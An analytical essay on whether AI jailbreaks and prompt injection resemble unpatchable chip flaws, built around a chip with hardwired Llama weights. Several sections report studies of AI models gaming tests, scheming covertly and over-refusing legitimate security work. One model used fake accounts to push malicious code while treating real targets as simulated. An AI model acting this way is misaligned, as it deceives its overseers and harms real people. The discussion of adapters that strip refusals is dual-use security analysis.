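Some customers may want a model that stays the same. *Hardwired*, a newsletter article about the HC1, argues that companies often keep one version of a model for months or years after building and testing a product around it. The users who campaigned to keep GPT-4o would presumably also like a model that nobody can retire.

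### AMD's purchase of Taalas

AMD (2026) announced on 6 August that it had agreed to buy Taalas and would combine the technology with its own Instinct AI chips. The purchase closed on 17 November. According to *AMD, 3조8000억원 규모 탈라스 인수 완료…AI 추론 공략* (박, 2026), the price was about $2.9 billion in cash and shares, including up to $1.4 billion that depends on certain conditions.

AMD may never sell the HC1 in large numbers. Taalas calls it a "technology demonstrator", and Futurum's *AMD Acquires Taalas to Advance AI Workload Optimization* (2026) suggests that AMD mainly wanted the two-month design process and the engineers behind it. This is a guess by Futurum, an advisory firm with clients in the industry, and not AMD's stated plan. SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026) reports that HC2 is meant for models of about 20 billion weights. Larger models would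 need several chips.

### Low-rank adapters

The HC1 also has some writable memory, which mostly holds temporary data such as the KV cache. This cache stores values computed for each token of a conversation so that the model does not have to compute them again. The writable memory can also hold low-rank adapters, which are small matrices that adjust the results of the fixed ones.

A neural network does most of its work by multiplying a list of numbers x by a matrix of weights W. An adapter adds a second, much smaller calculation:

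y = Wx + B(Ax)

Several of Llama 3.1 8B's matrices are 4,096 by 4,096, so each has 16,777,216 weights. In a rank-16 adapter, A is 16 by 4,096 and B is 4,096 by 16. Together they have 2 × 16 × 4,096 = 131,072 numbers, about 0.8 per cent as many as W.

The saving limits what the adapter can do. A reduces the 4,096 incoming numbers to 16, and B turns those 16 into 4,096 corrections, so the corrections can depend only on those 16 numbers. A higher rank allows more varied corrections but takes more memory.

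Memory is scarce because the adapter shares it with the conversation. Rank-16 adapters for all the large matrices in Llama's layers contain about 42 million numbers. The KV cache, which holds the conversation, needs 65,536 numbers per token, so adapters in the same number format would use as much memory as 640 tokens, or roughly 500 words of conversation.

A microcode update also goes into a small writable memory, but the two differ in how precisely they act:

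| | Microcode update | Low-rank adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Size compared with the fixed part | Less than 2% on Intel's Goldmont | About 0.8% for one matrix at rank 16 |
| After the power goes off | The computer must load it again | The computer must load it again |
| When it acts | When the processor reaches a chosen address | On every token |
| What it changes | The handling of one known case | The model's tendencies across many inputs |
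| How to check it | Compare the result with the specification | Try many prompts and look at the answers |

An engineer who patches one instruction can be fairly confident that the others work as before. An adapter trained to refuse one type of request may also make the model refuse harmless requests or answer unrelated questions a little worse, and nobody can test every prompt to check.

### A jailbreak found after the sale

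Suppose a company runs its customer-service chatbot on a server full of HC1 cards, and someone publishes a jailbreak that works on it. The company could start by training an adapter. It would collect examples of the jailbreak, pair them with refusals, and mix in ordinary questions and answers so that the model does not learn to refuse everything. Gradient descent would then adjust A and B without changing W. Llama's weights are public, so the company could do this on rented GPUs, but it should train with the chip's rounded weights, or the corrections may be slightly off.

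The adapter would probably stop the published prompt and some close variations. It is unlikely to do more, since developers of hosted models can change every weight and still have not eliminated jailbreaks. It would also only mitigate the flaw, because the original weights remain in the chip and anyone who controls the server can start the card without the adapter.

The company can replace a classifier outside the chip whenever a better one comes out, but the classifier may cancel much of the speed that the company paid for. If it took a tenth of a second to check the outline of that 14-chapter book, checking the outline would take longer than writing it. Building the classifier into another HC1 would make it faster, but nobody could then change its weights either. The low-compute probe that Anthropic's researchers developed would be hard to add later, because it reads the model's internal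 values while the model writes. The HC1 could send those values out only if its designers had included a way to do so before manufacture.

Replacing the cards would take at least two months and would only help if a better model existed. When Intel exchanged Pentiums, it knew that the new ones divided correctly. A newer Llama might resist the published jailbreak but be vulnerable to a slightly different one, and by then the company would have paid for a second set of cards. Retraining also tends to change weights throughout a network, so updating a model spread over many chips would mean replacing all of them. The Next Platform guesses that DeepSeek R1, a model with 671 billion weights, would need about 35 cards.

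The manufacturing may be affordable. Paresh Kharya, who was in charge of products at Taalas, told The Next Platform that training a model costs 100 times as much as manufacturing a reasonable number of chips with the model built in. But Taalas had not announced a price for the card, and customers could order replacements only if AMD kept making them.

That leaves accepting the flaw, which is sensible for the HC1 if the worst result is forbidden text. Anyone can download Llama 3.1 8B, a 2024 model, and run it without safeguards, even on a Raspberry Pi, though very slowly. A jailbroken HC1 would give an attacker the same answers faster. Prompt injection is a greater concern if the company's chatbot can issue refunds or look up customers' addresses. Limiting the chatbot's permissions would reduce that risk without changing the weights.

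### How far the comparison with open weights goes

*AI baked into silicon* (2026), a blog post about the HC1, argues that such chips have many of the security problems of open-weight models. The manufacturer cannot monitor their use, cut off a user or send out an update. But according to the post, removing a chip's safeguards is harder than retraining a downloaded model, and nobody can copy a chip like a file, so everyone who wants to misuse one has to get hold of one.

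The comparison with unpatchable hardware flaws fits a chip inside a toy or a pair of glasses better than it fits the HC1. Taalas designed the HC1 for data centres, and each card uses about 200 watts. The company hosted the model on its own cards and offered it as an online service, so it could record what users asked, close their accounts and put a classifier in front of the chip, even though it could not alter the weights. Fixing the weights in silicon therefore does not by itself remove the provider's control, but selling the chip to someone else does.

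The post is probably too optimistic about safeguards. It treats changing the adapter memory as a hack that would take some resources, but Taalas advertises adapters as a way for customers to adjust the model. Someone with an unlocked card could train an adapter to stop the model refusing. This would be easier than the company's task of fixing a jailbreak, because the attacker only has to weaken a general tendency to refuse, while the company has to make the model refuse however the request is worded. A manufacturer could make the chip accept only adapters it had signed, as processors do with microcode. Customers would then need its approval for every adjustment, and a flaw like EntrySign could still let attackers load theirs.

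The point about copying is stronger, though it does not apply to the HC1, because Llama's weights are already public. It would matter for a secret model that a company sold only in chips. Even then, every chip would physically contain the weights, and someone might read them out as Ken Shirriff did with the Pentium's division table. Reading billions of weights from a modern chip would be far harder and would take specialised equipment, but a government or a rival company might think it worthwhile. Only one group would have to succeed, because anyone could then copy the resulting file.

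Manufacturers can also recall chips, an advantage the post does not mention. A manufacturer knows how many it made and usually who bought them first, and it can offer an exchange, as Intel did. People who wanted to misuse the old version would keep it, as they would with a downloaded model, but they could not hand out copies in large numbers.

The post's main concern is disinformation, because even a small model can write persuasive lies. Its example is someone who buys a few thousand cheap devices and hacks them. At the HC1's speed, a single card could generate almost 1.5 billion tokens a day, far more than anyone could post without being noticed. Propagandists are therefore more likely to run out of believable accounts than text. They can also rent GPUs, which produce much more in total than their speed for one user suggests, because they answer many requests at once.

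The post's main recommendation is to test a model thoroughly before building it into millions of chips. This is good advice, but the available tests miss a lot, as OpenAI found with GPT-4o's flattery. Testing also has to stop when manufacturing begins. If someone discovers a jailbreak during the two months it takes to make the chips, the company must either discard the batch or ship chips that all have that weakness.

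## Where trained weights differ from silicon

The case for handling flaws in AI models the way Spectre was handled rests on three claims: nobody can change the layer that holds the flaw, defence therefore has to come from other layers, and experience with chips suggests that such defence keeps the risk tolerable. All three are at least roughly true of processors. How far they are true of a model depends on who holds the weights and what the attacker wants.

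| Case | What is fixed | Who can change it | Access an attacker needs | Cost of mitigation | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentium division flaw | A table in the circuits | Nobody | None (wrong answers arise by accident) | Slowdown of perhaps 20%, and rebuilt programs | Exchange by Intel |
| Meltdown | How the circuits handle forbidden reads | Nobody | A program on the computer | About 10% on kernel-heavy work, older chips | Newer chips |
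| Spectre | Speculative execution | Nobody | A program on the computer | Almost nothing to over 30% | No fast chip without it |
| checkm8, usbliter8 | Boot ROM | Nobody | The phone in hand | A longer passcode | A newer iPhone |
| Hosted model | Nothing | The provider | A prompt, or a planted web page | Perhaps 1% more computation, plus false alarms | About a day |
| Open-weight model | Nothing, but copies are out of the developer's reach | Whoever holds a copy | A copy | Up to each user | A new version, while old copies remain |
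| HC1 | Weights in the wiring | Nobody | A prompt | Adapter memory, slower answers | New cards after two months or more |

### Changing weights without knowing which

Except on chips like the HC1, weights are data, and a provider can overwrite all of a hosted model's weights within hours. But it doesn't know what values to write to fix a flaw. Nobody can list the weights responsible for a jailbreak the way an engineer could list the five wrong table entries that caused the Pentium's errors.

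Developers let training find the changes instead. Suppose a company wants to remove a jailbreak. It collects a set A of attacks, each paired with a refusal, and a set K of ordinary requests, each paired with the answer it wants to keep. Gradient descent then adjusts the weights w to reduce

L(w) = average error on A + λ × average error on K,

where λ sets how much the ordinary answers count. Prompts outside both sets do not appear in the formula. The model's answers to them can change anyway, because every prompt runs through the same weights, and the company finds out how only by trying them.

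In their 2023 workshop report, Musser and colleagues warned, based on expert judgement, that retraining a model to fix a vulnerability could be expensive or even infeasible, and could make the model worse at harmless work. Two experiments from 2025 had more mixed results.

OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deceptive behaviour, tried to train two OpenAI models out of covert actions, such as secretly doing a task badly or hiding a broken rule. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), by Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, describes how the researchers taught the models written principles against deception and trained them to reason about these principles before acting. In tests that differed from the training, the model o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent.

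That is a large improvement, but some serious cases remained. As a side effect, the training also made the models reason more often about whether they were being tested. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers raised this awareness and more common when they lowered it, so the researchers could not rule out that part of the improvement came from models recognising the tests.

Retraining worked much better for another team at OpenAI. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues studied models that were trained to write insecure code and then also gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. They report in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that further training on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to restore normal behaviour.

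This team had trained the flaw in deliberately, using a narrow set of bad examples, so it knew the cause. A developer facing a jailbreak rarely does. After security incidents involving its models in 2026, Anthropic searched the training of Claude Mythos 5 for the source of the model's biased reasoning, but could not identify a single root cause. The behaviour had become less common in its models over time, and the company's best guess was that newer training environments had helped.

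A defender of the Spectre comparison can reply, correctly for most practical purposes, that not knowing how to repair a flaw constrains a developer as much as read-only memory does. Either way, a company whose chatbot has a jailbreak today must defend it from outside. But training can still make the flaw harder to exploit, so the weights, unlike a faulty circuit, are part of the defence. And if someone finds a reliable repair, providers could deliver it to every user of a hosted model as soon as they had retrained it. Apple knows how to avoid the usbliter8 mistake but cannot use that knowledge to repair an iPhone XS.

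### Disagreement about what is wrong

A processor's manual specifies what each instruction should do, so an engineer can show that a result is wrong. There are about 10³⁸ possible pairs of double-precision numbers, far too many to test, but Edelman could still prove which divisors were safe on the Pentium because its divider applies the same few rules to every pair.

Llama 3.1 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, which allows roughly 10⁵¹¹ different prompts of 100 tokens. Nobody knows a rule for sorting them into safe and unsafe ones. Sinha and colleagues add that ordinary vulnerabilities tend to come from isolated mistakes, such as a missing check on a user's input, whereas an AI failure is often hard to explain even afterward.

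People also disagree about which answers count as failures. Musser and colleagues point out that an attacker can alter an image to fool a face recognition system, but sunglasses also make the system less accurate, and it is hard to say what separates ordinary use from an attack.

Chatbot providers also have trouble separating legitimate computer security requests from harmful ones. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, blocks penetration testing, in which testers legitimately attack a client's systems to find weaknesses. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55 per cent fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing. Blocks fell by about 60 per cent in computer security and 40 per cent in biology, and Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. If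 so, many of the earlier blocks were probably unnecessary. Linux developers, by contrast, did not have to judge whether a program had a good reason to read the kernel's memory.

The best reply is that Spectre did not violate a specification either, so engineers had to decide afterwards which boundaries to protect. A company can do the same for an AI agent. The rule "Send no money to an account that the user has not approved" is about as exact as a rule about memory, and ordinary software can enforce it without judging what the model wrote. Sinha and colleagues argue more generally that engineers can build a secure system from insecure components if they add the right controls.

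This answers the objection for agents, at least where the company can state the rule in advance. It does not help when the text itself is harmful. A filter for weapons instructions has to classify answers by their meaning, which is where the lack of a specification causes the most trouble.

### What an attacker needs

Finding a processor flaw takes rare skill, as does finding a universal jailbreak for a well-defended model, but the jailbreak is easier to reuse. A Spectre attacker has to run a program on the victim's computer and usually has to adapt it to the exact chip. The TONTOU attack, for example, stole data from AMD's Zen 2 processors but failed on Zen 4. A checkm8 attacker needs physical access to each phone. A jailbreak is text that anyone with an account can paste.

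Meltdown was an exception among the chip attacks because nearly the same code worked on most Intel machines. Jailbreaks can work even more widely, across models from competing companies. In 2023, however, Musser and colleagues expected that attacks might not carry over well even between versions of one model, since companies keep retraining their models and adapting them to local uses.

In summer 2023, Zou, Wang and colleagues used open-weight models to calculate strings of odd characters that also worked on other companies' models. The strings succeeded up to 84 per cent of the time on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and 66 per cent on Google's PaLM 2, but only 2.1 per cent on Anthropic's Claude 2. One possible reason is that one of the open models had learned from people's conversations with ChatGPT, and so resembled OpenAI's models more closely.

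*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger test, a public competition to attack 22 AI agents in 44 realistic scenarios. Participants made 1.8 million attempts at prompt injection, and more than 60,000 succeeded, about one in 30. The researchers then ran the best attacks against 19 models. Nearly all the models broke most of the rules within 10 to 100 attempts, and attacks that worked on one model often worked on others. Larger and more capable models were not much safer.

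Newer models do better on such tests. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a prompt injection benchmark from Gray Swan, the company that ran the competition. But customers may overlook that if two vendors' models share a weakness, using one to check the other gives less protection than it would if they failed independently.

Criminals and spies have also used jailbreaks, whereas nobody has publicly confirmed a theft through Meltdown or Spectre. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and had succeeded in a few cases. The attackers split the work into harmless-looking tasks and told Claude it was helping a security firm test its defences.

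The strongest argument for calling the risk tolerable is that Anthropic noticed the campaign, closed the accounts and warned the victims. A provider sees every request to a hosted model, whereas Intel cannot tell when someone is running a Spectre attack and cannot switch off the attacker's processor.

The possible harm also grows as models improve, whereas a Spectre attack in 2026 steals the same kinds of data as one in 2018. Anthropic tested how many of 1,829 published software vulnerabilities its models could rediscover. According to Pogorelec, Mythos 5.2 found 89.6 per cent, compared with 81.3 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off. Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, so an attacker who got past all its safeguards would gain a better tool than attackers could get that way before.

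The history of chip flaws therefore gives little support for calling jailbreaks tolerable. It mainly shows what happens when an attack is difficult and attackers have easier options. A better argument is that providers can monitor hosted models and respond quickly, but this has nothing to do with chips and doesn't apply to downloaded weights.

### New chips and new models

When chip designers know the cause of a flaw, they can reliably remove it in a new chip, as Intel's designers did with Meltdown. But new chips can also introduce flaws, such as the one eventually found in the iPhone XS, and Spectre has persisted through every generation because designers want to keep the speculative execution it exploits.

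Even a flaw that training has reduced in a model may return, because the developer cannot identify the part that made the difference. Safety can also improve in one respect and worsen in another. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 resisted prompt injection well but did slightly worse on alignment tests than the earlier Mythos Preview. It sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to complete a user's task, and readings of its internal values suggested that it recognised these actions as violations. In September, Anthropic called Mythos 5.1 its most robust model yet on an outside benchmark for prompt injection, but the model did about as well as its predecessor in longer conversations with users making harmful requests.

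AI providers get more chances to improve their products than chipmakers do. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026, Mythos 5.1 in September and Mythos 5.2 in November. It announced that 5.2 was also faster and cheaper than 5.1, so many customers had reasons besides safety to switch. AMD's engineers, by contrast, were writing a new Spectre mitigation in 2026 for processors as old as Zen 1, which went on sale in 2017.

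A filter that lasts six months may be good enough for a model, while a kernel mitigation may have to last ten years. However, testers have to start again with each model release. They can rerun old attacks, but they cannot assume that a new model resists an attack because its predecessor did.

### Behaving differently in a test

Behrens could measure how much Spectre mitigations slowed processors by rerunning benchmarks, because a processor runs a benchmark the same way it runs any other program. Run times vary slightly, but they don't depend on the purpose of the run. Testers can no longer assume that recent AI models behave the same way in a test as in ordinary use.

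Fortune (2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised tests and told researchers, "I'd prefer if we were just honest about what's happening." *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out that it was taking BrowseComp, which tests how well models find obscure information on the web, and decrypted the answers.

Anthropic looked inside Mythos 5.2's network for signs that the model believed it was being tested. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal values reviewed each transcript of an automated behaviour test, and a judge then scored the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the readings connected the model's belief that it was being tested to a concrete choice it made. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5,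 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5.

cheema (2026) gives these figures in a LessWrong essay, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, and objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. A model that recognises a test might act more carefully, or more recklessly because nothing seems to be at stake. Without an estimate, readers cannot tell whether the model behaved better or worse in the tests than it would in real use.

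A small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice gave models a task with a tempting shortcut, then repeated it with an added sentence to tell them that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34 per cent of runs without the sentence and 7 per cent with it. Fable 5.1's rate hardly moved, falling from 57 to 53 per cent. Peralice spent only a couple of days on the work and calls it very tentative. It tested only one change to the prompt, which was the most telling of those in an earlier post.

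Mistaken recognition can be dangerous too. In July 2026, while Britain's AISI was testing its hacking ability, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into software belonging to real people outside the test. It used fake accounts to press a developer to approve the code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

AISI's researchers recreated the situation in simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model often reasoned that its targets were part of the test, and gave invalid justifications. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other providers behaved similarly, though less often. The researchers advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even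 when a model reasons that the situation is simulated.

Newer models did better in these investigations, but XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. The cause may be improved training, or the models may have recognised the test. OpenAI and Apollo Research had the same doubt after their experiment with o3. A chip maker can settle such a question by rerunning the test, but an AI developer needs a test that the model cannot distinguish from ordinary work, or evidence from ordinary work itself.

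### Internet routing and MD5

The old flaw in the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), which Sinha and colleagues mention beside Spectre as a precedent, is in some ways a closer match for prompt injection. Each network on the internet announces to its neighbours which blocks of addresses it can reach, and they pass the announcement on. If two announcements overlap, routers follow the one for the smaller block. The original protocol has no way to check that a network is entitled to announce the addresses.

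In February 2008 Pakistan Telecom tried to block YouTube inside Pakistan by announcing a route for 256 addresses within YouTube's block of 1,024. The announcement leaked to the rest of the world, and for about two hours much of YouTube's traffic went to Pakistan. In 2018 attackers did this deliberately, diverting traffic meant for an Amazon service and stealing about $150,000 in cryptocurrency.

As with prompt injection, a system using BGP, the internet's routing protocol, acts on a stranger's message as if the message had authority. The attacker does not need to run a program on the victim's computer, and there have been real victims. People kept using the internet anyway, so BGP is better evidence than Spectre that society can live with an insecure foundation under frequent attack.

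The comparison with BGP is a poor guide to the remedy, however, because engineers know how to secure BGP. The holder of a block of addresses can sign a record of which network may announce it, and routers can reject announcements that do not match. By 2024 such records covered more than half of the routes on the internet. An attacker can still forge the path listed in an announcement. Signed paths would prevent that, but few networks use them because they bring little benefit until neighbouring networks do the same.

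BGP stays insecure because thousands of networks would have to change together to secure it. An AI provider can change its model on its own, but does not know what change would fix the flaw. Sinha and colleagues observe that AI is not yet locked into insecure designs. That is encouraging for the software around models, where companies could still agree on safer ways to connect agents to tools, but less so for the weights. David C's objection to the comparison with SQL injection also applies here, since programmers had a working fix for that flaw.

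MD5, a broken algorithm for fingerprinting files, is the closest match to AI models in where its flaw lies. The weakness was in the algorithm itself, so everything that relied on it was weak too. Spring and colleagues give the older encryption standard DES as another example. If language models are weak because of how developers train them, that would explain why the same attack works on competing products and why a new model so often has the same weakness as earlier ones.

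The industry dealt with MD5's weakness by moving to other algorithms, but the move was slow. In 2004, researchers published two inputs with the same MD5 fingerprint. In 2008, another group used the weakness to forge a certificate that would have let them impersonate any secure website. In 2024, researchers found that attackers could still exploit MD5 in RADIUS, a protocol that many organisations use to control who can log in to their networks.

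Organisations that used MD5 could at least replace it with newer algorithms that don't have its known weakness. AI developers have no comparable substitute for gradient descent. MD5's failure was also indisputable, since two different files either have the same fingerprint or they don't.

Responsibility is also clearer for a flaw in a shared standard. Under the rules for CVE numbers, a flaw in a protocol gets a single number if there is no secure way to use the protocol. Spring and colleagues note that this makes it clear that the protocol's designer or standards body has to fix the flaw. Gradient descent has no standards body, so a flaw that all language models share is for now a separate problem for each company that trains one.
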